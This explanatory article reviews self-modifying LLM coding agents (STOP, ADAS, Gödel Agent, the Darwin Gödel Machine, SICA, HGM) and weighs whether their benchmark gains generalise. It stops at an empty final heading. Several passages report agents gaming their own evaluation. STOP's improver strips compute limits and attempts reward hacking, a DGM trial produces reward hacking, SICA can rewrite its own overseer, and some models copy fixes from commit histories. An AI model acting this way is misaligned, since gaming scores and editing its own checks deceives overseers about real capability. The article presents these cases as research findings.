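# Self-modifying LLM agent systems with few fixed roles, and whether their gains carry across domains

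## What a self-modifying agent system is, and what stays fixed in it

A self-modifying agent system is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks and rewrites its own instructions, tools or code to do them better. In one large family of these systems, the language model stays fixed and only the software around it changes. In this family, people decide just a few things beforehand: roughly, what counts as a good result and which parts of the program the system may edit.

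Such systems can raise their scores a good deal on the benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) that they practise on, but it is much less clear whether they also improve at other tasks. An agent that has rewritten itself while repairing Python programs may have found a better way to work, or it may have adapted to the quirks of one collection of programs, and its final score alone can't show which happened. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that, for self-modifying systems in general, benchmark gains do not by themselves establish improvement outside the tasks that produced them.

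### The model and the scaffold

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the parameters of the foundation model, the trained language model that the agent calls. $\Sigma$ (sigma) is the scaffold, everything around the model that makes it an agent. Many papers from 2026 call it the harness. The survey splits the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which is the code that decides, for example, when to call the model again and when to stop. If the model stays frozen, $\theta$ needs no index, and the agent's history is a sequence $(\theta, \Sigma_0), (\theta, \Sigma_1), \dots$. The first version, called the seed agent, is written by humans.

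*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for self-modification: the change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persist and alter later behaviour, and the system must start some of the exploration itself. An agent that notices a mistake halfway through a task and tries again fails the second condition, because it has changed only its working notes, which are lost when the task ends. The survey treats full autonomy as an aspiration rather than the norm.

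### One round of self-modification

A hypothetical agent adds up the receipts in expense claims. Its scaffold is a prompt, a file of tools and a short control program. Its owners have twenty claims with known totals.

The agent works through the twenty claims and gets eleven right. The same model, given a different prompt, then reads the records of the nine failures. In five of them the receipts came from Germany, where "1.250,00" means twelve hundred and fifty, and the adding tool had read the amount as 1.25. The model writes a new number-reading function into the tools file. A check then tests whether the program starts and can total one easy claim. It fails because of a misspelt name, so the model reads the error message and fixes the line. The new version runs on all twenty claims and gets fifteen right. It has gained the five German claims and lost one American claim, where it misreads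 "1,250". A new version is kept if it scores higher than the previous one, so $\Sigma_1$ replaces $\Sigma_0$ and the next round starts from there. If the score had fallen, the program would have discarded the edit.

The records in this case show why the new version should be better, but the scores alone would be weak evidence. Six claims changed their outcome, five of them for the better. If the edit had done nothing and each change were a coin flip, five or more of the six would still be favourable about one time in nine. When a system tries dozens of edits and keeps the best, some of its measured improvement will be due to chance.

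Every such loop contains four jobs: solving, editing, scoring and selecting. The task agent solves, and the meta agent edits the scaffold to produce new versions. An ordinary program usually does the scoring by comparing answers with known ones. Selecting means deciding what to keep and what to edit next. Many systems store every version in an archive, from which new versions can branch, and then need a rule for parent selection, the choice of which stored version to modify. The pseudocode in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) follows this loop. It chooses some context from the archive, writes and debugs a new agent, evaluates it, adds it to the archive with its score, and repeats. The jobs need not be separate programs, and one model may well do both the solving and the editing.

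Scoring is often the job that takes the most compute. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing $M$ candidates on $N$ tasks takes $MN$ runs. Designers therefore tend to reuse a small set of tasks. The paper also warns that repeatedly optimising against a fixed set may encourage adaptation to that benchmark.

### What "few fixed roles" means

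Many agent systems built on language models divide work among roles that their designers wrote in advance. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models a software company with five roles. The Product Manager turns a request into a requirements document, the Architect turns that into a design, the Project Manager assigns the work, the Engineer writes the code and the QA Engineer tests it, always in that order. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses conversation instead of documents, but keeps a chain of design, coding and testing in which two agents with set roles discuss each subtask. *Think-on-Process* (2024) counts seven roles in ChatDev, from chief executive to tester.

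These systems can correct their own output. MetaGPT's Engineer runs its code, reads the errors and tries again, up to three times. This improves the customer's program, but no agent has the job of changing MetaGPT's five roles or its procedure, so the next project starts with the same ones. Keeping them fixed can cause problems. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes how MetaGPT's files pile up where the Architect's initial design placed them, even when the task expects them somewhere else.

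In a system with few fixed roles, people specify only the four jobs, or some of them, and leave the task agent's internal organisation open. The agent may stay a single prompt or grow into a panel of critics. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a model wrote agents for mathematics problems and named the best one "Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture", although nobody had required it to use roles.

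### From proof to testing

The theoretical ancestor of these systems is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed as a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, provided it first proves that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows of the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the expected sum of future rewards $r$ up to the end of the machine's life at time $T$, given the machine's state $s$ and its environment:

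$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

The searcher generates candidate rewrites along with attempted proofs. It makes a rewrite only if it finds a proof that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now has higher utility than waiting for one. Schmidhuber shows that each accepted rewrite is therefore globally optimal relative to the utility function and the axioms, assuming the axioms are consistent.

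The drawback is that the machine must skip every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, sufficiently rich formal systems, if consistent, contain true statements they cannot prove, and a real machine also has limited time and memory. Agents built on language models have a more basic problem, because there are no usable axioms for how a model will react to a new prompt or tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a coding agent that rewrites its own code, gives the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but may confuse an agent in another. The paper calls such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, and its system tests each change on a benchmark instead.

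The move to testing had begun two years before. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short "improver", a program that asks a language model $L$ for better versions of some piece of code and returns the version with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The score $\hat{u}$ of an improver is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. With GPT-4, average performance on fresh instances of the practice problem rose over one to three rounds, across five independent runs. It fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so whether the loop helped or harmed depended on $\theta$. Zelikman and colleagues note that this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the model does not change.

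*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), by Hu and colleagues, uses a fixed meta agent to write other agents. The meta agent, which runs on GPT-4, reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new idea, writes it as a Python function, reviews it twice for novelty and repairs it up to five times if it crashes. After 30 rounds on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, the best agent scored 53.4% on test problems, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed method, with both running on GPT-3.5.

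In Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, the editor became editable too. They write $\pi$ for the policy that solves tasks and $I$ for the procedure that updates it, and let each step change both:

$$\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

The feedback $r_t$ and the goal $g$ come from outside the agent. While running, the agent reads and overwrites its own code in memory. It reached 64.2% on MGSM, about eleven points above ADAS when both were tested with the same model. On reading comprehension, general knowledge and science questions, the two scored within about one and a half points of each other, so the evidence that it helps to let an agent change the code it uses to modify itself comes mostly from MGSM.

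### Why some boundary remains

The editable boundary separates what a system may change about itself from what people keep fixed. This boundary differs among the three early systems.

| System | Solving | Editing | Scoring | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | editable | editable, same program as the solver | fixed | mostly inside the editable program |
| ADAS | editable | fixed | fixed | fixed: every working agent enters the archive |
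| Gödel Agent | editable | editable | fixed | editable: the agent decides whether to go on or revert |

Scoring is the only job that the agent cannot change in any of the three systems, and an example from STOP shows why. Zelikman and colleagues first put the limits on computing budget in the improver's prompt, which the improver could edit. Later versions of the improver removed the limits and attempted reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function.

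The frozen model matters for a different reason: without it, nobody can tell what caused a gain. Yin and colleagues also ran Gödel Agent without restrictions, and it scored 90.6% on MGSM, which they attributed mainly to the agent calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. Using a stronger model is sensible for an agent, but we can learn little from the score about the quality of its scaffold.

A self-modifying agent also needs a working copy of its code stored outside it, because it can damage the code it uses to improve itself and then be unable to make repairs. In 100 trials of Gödel Agent on MGSM, four stopped unexpectedly, typically because of such damage. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 trials, and 14 ended below the starting policy.

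Even the Gödel machine, which can change all of its own software, runs on hardware with set rules and takes its rewards from outside. It can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. A standard has to exist before the first edit, because otherwise "better" has no meaning. But people can move the boundary between what is fixed and what the agent can change. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, lets the agent rewrite the part that improves it.

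### Five claims that share one name

Write $S_D(\theta, \Sigma)$ for an agent's average score on a set of tasks $D$. The gain from $T$ rounds of editing is then

$$G_D(\theta) = S_D(\theta, \Sigma_T) - S_D(\theta, \Sigma_0)$$

Researchers say that a gain "generalises" when they mean any of five things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that the gain holds on other tasks from the same benchmark. Testing it requires several independent runs, and $D$ must consist of tasks that nobody has used to edit or select agents. The seed agent must be tested on the same tasks. STOP meets this standard with 50 new problem instances and five runs. ADAS meets it less well on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Hu and colleagues searched with 20 puzzles and tested on 60 others, but they used the test scores to pick agents for further study. The top agent's score of 13.7%,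 against 8.0% for the best hand-designed method, is therefore partly due to luck in that selection.

A gain may also carry over to another benchmark in the same domain. A fair test runs the agent on the new benchmark without further editing and compares it with methods that use the same model. The best agent developed on MGSM scored 69.5% on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed method. On the harder GSM-Hard, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. The 95% intervals are around three points either way, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

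Transfer to another foundation model means that $G_D(\theta')$ is positive for a new model $\theta'$. Testing this requires running both the old and the new scaffold on that model, because a stronger model raises every scaffold's score. When Hu and colleagues swapped GPT-3.5 for Claude Sonnet on ARC, even plain step-by-step prompting went from 6.0% to 25.3%. Only one of their three transferred agents clearly outscored Self-Refine, a hand-designed method in which the model revises its own answers. The agents scored 38.7%, 39.7% and 48.3%, and Self-Refine scored 39.3%.

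Cross-domain transfer means that an agent improved on one kind of task also does better on a different kind. The evidence should include the seed agent's score in the new domain, preferably with a similar number of model calls, and the score of an agent evolved directly in that domain. The results for ADAS are mixed. On reading comprehension, agents evolved on mathematics scored up to 71.9 out of 100, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed method and 79.4 for an agent evolved on reading comprehension, so less than half of the available gain transferred. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the transferred agents scored between 62.4% and 67.0% and the best hand-designed method scored 65.9%. This is no detectable gain, although Hu and colleagues describe their agents as better in every domain. Some gains could not transfer at all. Gödel Agent, set to solve the number puzzle Game of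 24, eventually replaced its model calls with a search algorithm and reached 100%, but that algorithm can't be used for reading comprehension.

The most ambitious claim is that the ability to improve agents carries over to a new domain. The test is to move the editor to that domain and see whether it produces better task agents than the original editor does, given the same starting agent, model and number of attempts. Without the original editor as a control, the result may show only that the model is good at writing code. STOP contains an early version of this test. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver refined on one problem (predicting labels of bit strings when some training labels are wrong) and applied it to five others. It beat the seed improver on all five, by 75.1% to 21.2% on a logic problem called 3SAT but only by 22.1% to 20.6% on an assignment problem. They tested a single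 improver, chosen because it performed well, and all five problems were algorithmic puzzles with automatic scoring. The test measured how well the improver improved solutions, but not whether it had become better at producing further improvers.

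## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the loop of solving, editing, scoring and selecting to a coding agent's own source code, and keeps every version that still works in an archive. Zhang and colleagues ran it on two benchmarks with the foundation model frozen. They think such a system could one day rewrite its own training scripts and produce a new model, but they didn't test this because training is expensive and would complicate the experiment.

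### What the two benchmarks measure

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real problems in existing software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and the text of the issue, and must write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patch counts as working if it passes tests that the agent can't see.

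Polyglot consists of exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, with names like "bowling", "poker" and "pig-latin". The agent usually writes a solution from scratch in a single file, and hidden tests check it. The public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only one try. They also considered Polyglot less likely than SWE-bench to be in the models' training data.

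### From a failed task to a new agent

The seed agent is deliberately simple, with two tools and one prompt that gives the location of the code, the problem, and the way to run the project's tests. One tool runs shell commands. The other views and edits only whole files, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change a single line with this tool. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini solves the tasks and Claude edits the agent's code.

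In each iteration, the system chooses a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. Its prompt contains the parent's source code, the log of the failed attempt, the task, the parent's patch, and the hidden tests with their results. The model must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not specific to any project, and write it up as a GitHub issue about the agent's own code. The prompt also includes a fair amount of human advice, such as to avoid endless loops and not to force the agent to use a particular tool.

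The parent receives the issue much like a SWE-bench task, except that the code to fix is its own. It writes a patch, and the patched copy is the child.

The main text of the DGM paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but the appendix shows that a different model does this, using a prompt that the agent cannot change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later called this step a bottleneck for that reason.

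o1 has access to the hidden tests, so it could propose changes that hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of hard-coding, although a separate trial with a different goal did produce reward hacking. Even without hard-coding, the edits respond to failures on the same tasks that later determine the agent's score.

The system scores each child in stages because running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about \$350. Every child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140, so only the strongest versions are scored on 200 tasks. Polyglot has two stages, and a child must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the next 50.

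A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however badly it scores. The experiment ran for 80 iterations on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest.

### Why one agent can do both jobs

The design depends on the similarity between SWE-bench tasks and self-modification. Both require the agent to patch Python code in response to an issue, but in self-modification the code is the agent's own. A new tool that helps the agent find the right lines in a large web framework should also help it find the right lines in its own files, so the benchmark score can also serve as an estimate of how well the agent will make its next edit to itself.

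Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. It is only partly true even within coding, because writing a patch for a well-described issue takes a different skill from working out which change would improve an agent. In the DGM, o1 does most of the latter. The assumption fails more clearly outside coding. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which does not make it better at changing its own code. In that paper's experiments, the original DGM had median scores of zero on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots.

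### How the system picks a parent

If the system always edited its best agent, it could get stuck with a version that scores well but is hard to improve. If it picked parents at random, it would waste most of its budget on weak ones. The rule in the DGM paper's appendix is a compromise. Let $a_i$ be the fraction of tasks that agent $i$ solved, and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. Then

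$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(a_i - a_{mid})}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ becomes the next parent. The term $s_i$ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the score passes the midpoint $a_{mid}$. Dividing by $1 + n_i$ shifts attention towards agents with few children. No agent's probability is ever zero, except that the DGM leaves out any agent with a perfect score.

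The DGM fixes the midpoint $a_{mid}$ at 0.5. *Hyperagents* sets it to the mean of the three highest scores in the archive, so it rises as the agents improve.

Suppose the archive holds three agents with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which have 4, 0 and 0 working children respectively. With the adaptive rule, the midpoint is about 0.367, and the calculation goes as follows.

| Score $a_i$ | Working children $n_i$ | $s_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Probability $p_i$ |
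|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The best agent has already produced four working children, so it is no more likely to be chosen than the worst one. Most of the probability goes to the agent that scores nearly as well as the best and has no children yet.

In this example the fixed midpoint would give similar figures (0.24, 0.65 and 0.11). The choice of midpoint matters more when scores are high. Under the fixed rule, two childless agents with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have $s$ values of 0.98 and 0.95, so the system would be only slightly more likely to select the better one. With an adaptive midpoint of 0.85, the values are 0.62 and 0.38.

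In both versions of the rule, $n_i$ counts only working children, so an agent whose edits always break its code keeps its full weight, and the system may keep choosing it.

### How much the agent improved

After 80 iterations, the DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the very basic seed agent. This roughly matched the human-designed agent OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. OpenHands was then the best open-source agent whose result the SWE-bench team had checked.

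Those 200 tasks are a narrow sample, though. The appendix lists 153 from Django, a framework for building websites, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, 22 from the astronomy library Astropy, and none from the benchmark's other nine projects. The same tasks also guided the choice of parents, so the agent scored 50% on tasks that had been used to develop it.

The Polyglot result is more informative about new tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 practice tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes them. *Hyperagents* lists 60 practice tasks and 165 others, for a total of 225. If both agents did as well on the 50 practice tasks in the full test as they had before, the success rate on the remaining 175 rose from roughly 14% to 29%. That is a gain of 14 or 15 points, compared with 24 points on the 50 practice tasks. Some of the improvement was probably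 adaptation to the practice tasks, but a good part of it was not.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the whole Polyglot run three times. The final scores on the practice tasks averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result does not depend on one lucky run.

### What happens without self-editing or the archive

Two ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system) test the DGM's main ideas. In one, the seed agent makes every edit, so agents get better at solving tasks but the editor never changes. The other removes the archive, and the system always edits its latest working version. Zhang and colleagues also tried a greedy variant that always edits the best agent so far.

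| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Seed agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress because it couldn't go back after a bad edit. In the full run on SWE-bench, the best agent's lineage included two drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage.

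With a fixed editor that never got better at editing, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, or roughly three fifths of the improvement. The remaining 10 or 11 points are the evidence for self-improvement in the stronger sense, where the agent also gets better at editing. The share of child agents that could still edit code is consistent with this, at 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed editor. But the share was also 32.5% without the archive, where the agent does edit itself, so self-editing can't be the whole explanation.

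A full SWE-bench run cost about \$22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with the fixed editor or without the archive cost about \$10,000 for the same number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. That may be true, but we don't know what the fixed editor would have achieved with another \$12,000. The repeated runs also cover only the full system on Polyglot. On that benchmark, the gap between the full system and the ablations is several times the spread between runs, but SWE-bench has no repeated runs to support the same comparison.

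### The tools it built

A programmer might have suggested any of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent. One lets the agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Another replaces the whole-file editor with a command that swaps one piece of text for another, and makes no change if the text to be replaced is missing or appears more than once. A third handles conversations that grow too long for the model by keeping the two latest messages and having the model summarise everything before them.

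The remaining edits changed how the agent works through a task. It began to check its patches and try again if a patch was empty or changed only test files. Later it produced up to three candidate patches, ran the project's existing tests on each, and kept the best. If candidates tied, it used another model call to choose between them. A final edit showed the agent its earlier attempts and their test results before it tried again. The best Polyglot agent also came to make up to three attempts and store them with their test results.

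The agent only partly invented some of these features. The function for breaking ties and a prompt for running the project's tests already appear among the unchanged lines of the earliest edit in the list, so the agent's contribution there was to connect parts that people had written. That is still useful. Zhang and colleagues also found that different versions of the same feature could perform very differently, so an archive that allows several attempts at one idea has some value.

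Making three attempts also costs more than making one. The better agents cost more to run, although Zhang and colleagues note that some expensive agents performed worse than cheaper ones. None of the ablations gives the seed agent three attempts and the same selection step as a control, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better tools and how much from spending more on each task.

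### Other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues then ran the seed agent and the best evolved agents under conditions that the search had not used.

| Test | Seed agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
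| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well to other models. The gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger than with the model used in the search. This may be partly because the seed agent limited the newer model, since the seed agent scored no better with 3.7 than with 3.5. Once the agent could edit a few lines at a time and retry, the stronger model could use more of its ability.

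By contrast, the Polyglot agent's gains with the two Claude models amount to about three extra tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but I don't think they support that. The Polyglot results also show how much the model matters compared with the scaffold. The seed agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of self-modification.

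Transfer between the benchmarks was just as uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself (16.5 points). The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved there. That is about nine more tasks in 200, too few to rule out luck. Better file editing helps with almost any program, but what the agent learned from short single-file exercises seems to have been less useful in a large codebase.

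Zhang and colleagues also evolved an agent only on Polyglot's Python tasks and then ran it on the other languages. It did slightly worse there than an agent evolved on all six languages, but clearly better than the seed agent and Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed for over a year using Polyglot as a benchmark. All these tests stay within programming, so they don't measure transfer to other domains.

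### SICA: the best version makes the next edit

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system, SICA, built at about the same time. SICA also solves programming tasks and edits its own code, but it has no separate diagnosis model. The agent itself looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, decides on an improvement and makes it.

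SICA chooses its next version greedily. Whichever version has the highest utility so far becomes both the editor and the code to edit. The utility of an attempt depends on its score $p$ (between 0 and 1), its cost $c$ in dollars and its time $t$ in seconds:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

If the agent reaches the five-minute limit, the system stops it and halves $U$. An agent that solves a problem in two minutes for \$2 scores 0.85. One that fails after a minute, having spent \$1, scores 0.425. One that has the right answer in place but runs out of time, having spent \$5, scores 0.31, less than the agent that failed after a minute scores.

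SICA's seed agent was much more elaborate than the DGM's. It could delegate work to three sub-agents, for coding, general problem-solving and reasoning. An overseer model checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from the task, and could cancel a running agent. SICA could also rewrite the overseer's code, so it could change one of its own checks.

Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 iterations, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about \$7,000. The score on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%, but not steadily. Versions 12 to 15 scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and 53% is the highest of 16 measurements. The true improvement is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 36 points, though still large.

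Robeyns and colleagues point out that the five-minute limit, which has little to do with coding skill, probably also lowered the early versions' scores, and that much of the initial gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. Like the DGM, SICA began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote a better one. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name, and its SWE-bench score went from 27% to 47%. The tool relies on the structure of Python code, and the benchmarks were mostly Python.

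The gains on other programming tasks were modest. The agent's score rose from 65% to 71% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, and from 35% to 40% on a task that involves locating definitions in a codebase.

Robeyns and colleagues also ran the loop separately on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but found little improvement. The reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini, which on its own scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA at its high-effort setting. The seed agent averaged 76% across the two, less than o3-mini alone. In many runs the main agent simply passed the question to the sub-agent. Some of the reasoning aids that SICA added may have disrupted the model's chain of thought. This experiment doesn't show whether coding improvements transfer, because SICA started afresh on the new tasks. But it suggests that editing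 a scaffold achieves little when the model can already solve most of the problems alone.

SICA's early ideas tended to shape its later ones, so poor first suggestions, such as caching open files, were often followed by variations on them. The DGM's greedy variant, which Zhang and colleagues built to imitate SICA's rule, scored about 10 points lower than the full DGM on SWE-bench. Both observations favour branching from several versions. The two systems' scores of 50% and 53% can't be used to rank them, because their tasks, time limits and seed agents differed.

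### What the SWE-bench audits change

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, advised against using it to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI also examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

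Faulty tests lower the score of any agent, so they can't easily explain why an evolved agent beats its seed on the same tasks. They matter more near the top of the scale, where the best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The DGM and SICA scored well below that level.

Contamination is harder to dismiss. The seed and evolved agents use the same model, so they share whatever it memorised. But an agent that edits files more reliably and makes several attempts has more chances to turn a partly memorised fix into a working patch. The evolved agent's gain on SWE-bench could therefore be larger than its gain on unfamiliar code. OpenAI's findings concern the models of early 2026 and don't establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorised these particular tasks. Still, Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in foundation models' training data. This is a good reason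 to give more weight to the DGM's Polyglot results, even though they are less impressive.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Self-modifying agents are especially exposed to this kind of shortcut, because a version that starts looking up answers in the history scores higher, and the selection rules of both the DGM and SICA would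 make it more likely to become a parent.

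## Huxley-Gödel Machine, Mendel Gödel Machine and ELITE: deciding which changes to keep

The DGM and SICA both favour high-scoring agents as parents, although the DGM also counts how many children an agent already has. This makes sense if agents that solve more tasks also have better descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) found a weak link between the two.

In completed searches on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between an agent's own score and the best score among its descendants was 0.28 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27. An agent with a high score is therefore slightly more likely to have strong descendants, but a system that relies on scores to choose parents will often use its budget on lineages that don't improve.

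### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that $a'$ solves. The expectation is over the ways the search could continue if the system modifies $a$ now.

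Nobody can know this value halfway through a search, so HGM estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose a search has produced two lineages, and each agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Own score | Solved by the clade | Estimated CMP |
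|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| A1, child of A | 7 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| A2, child of A | 5 | 25% | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| B | 9 | 45% | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| B1, child of B | 12 | 60% | 27 of 40 | 68% |
| B2, child of B1 | 15 | 75% | 15 of 20 | 75% |

A scores higher than B, but both of A's children scored worse than A, while B's child and grandchild each improved on their parent. B is therefore the better parent. B's descendants look better still as parents, because if a clade does better than its founder, at least one branch below the founder must do better than the clade as a whole. In practice, the estimate mostly shifts effort from one lineage to another, and then further down the good one.

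HGM chooses parents partly at random. For each agent, it draws a number from a Beta distribution that is centred near the clade's success rate and narrows as test results accumulate. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. In the example, B's draw would be higher than A's about 99% of the time early in the search. If HGM used only the two agents' own results, A's draw would be higher about four times out of five. As the budget runs down, HGM narrows the distributions further, so its choices become less random.

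The DGM tests every new agent on at least ten tasks straight away. HGM runs one test at a time, mostly on agents that are doing well, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. So 100 tests allow about 16 agents, and 800 allow about 55.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP values could imitate the Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no resources and that every modification takes the same amount. The theorem is a reason to care about CMP, but it doesn't guarantee anything about HGM, which only estimates CMP. HGM's estimate averages over the clade, whereas the definition takes the clade's best member.

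The evidence for the estimate is better, though uneven. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. The resulting estimate had a correlation with the best descendant's score of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to predictions based on many tests. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. The estimate also depends on having descendants. An agent without children is the only member of its clade, so HGM has to judge it by its own score, as the earlier systems do.

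### What HGM gained on SWE-bench Verified and Lite

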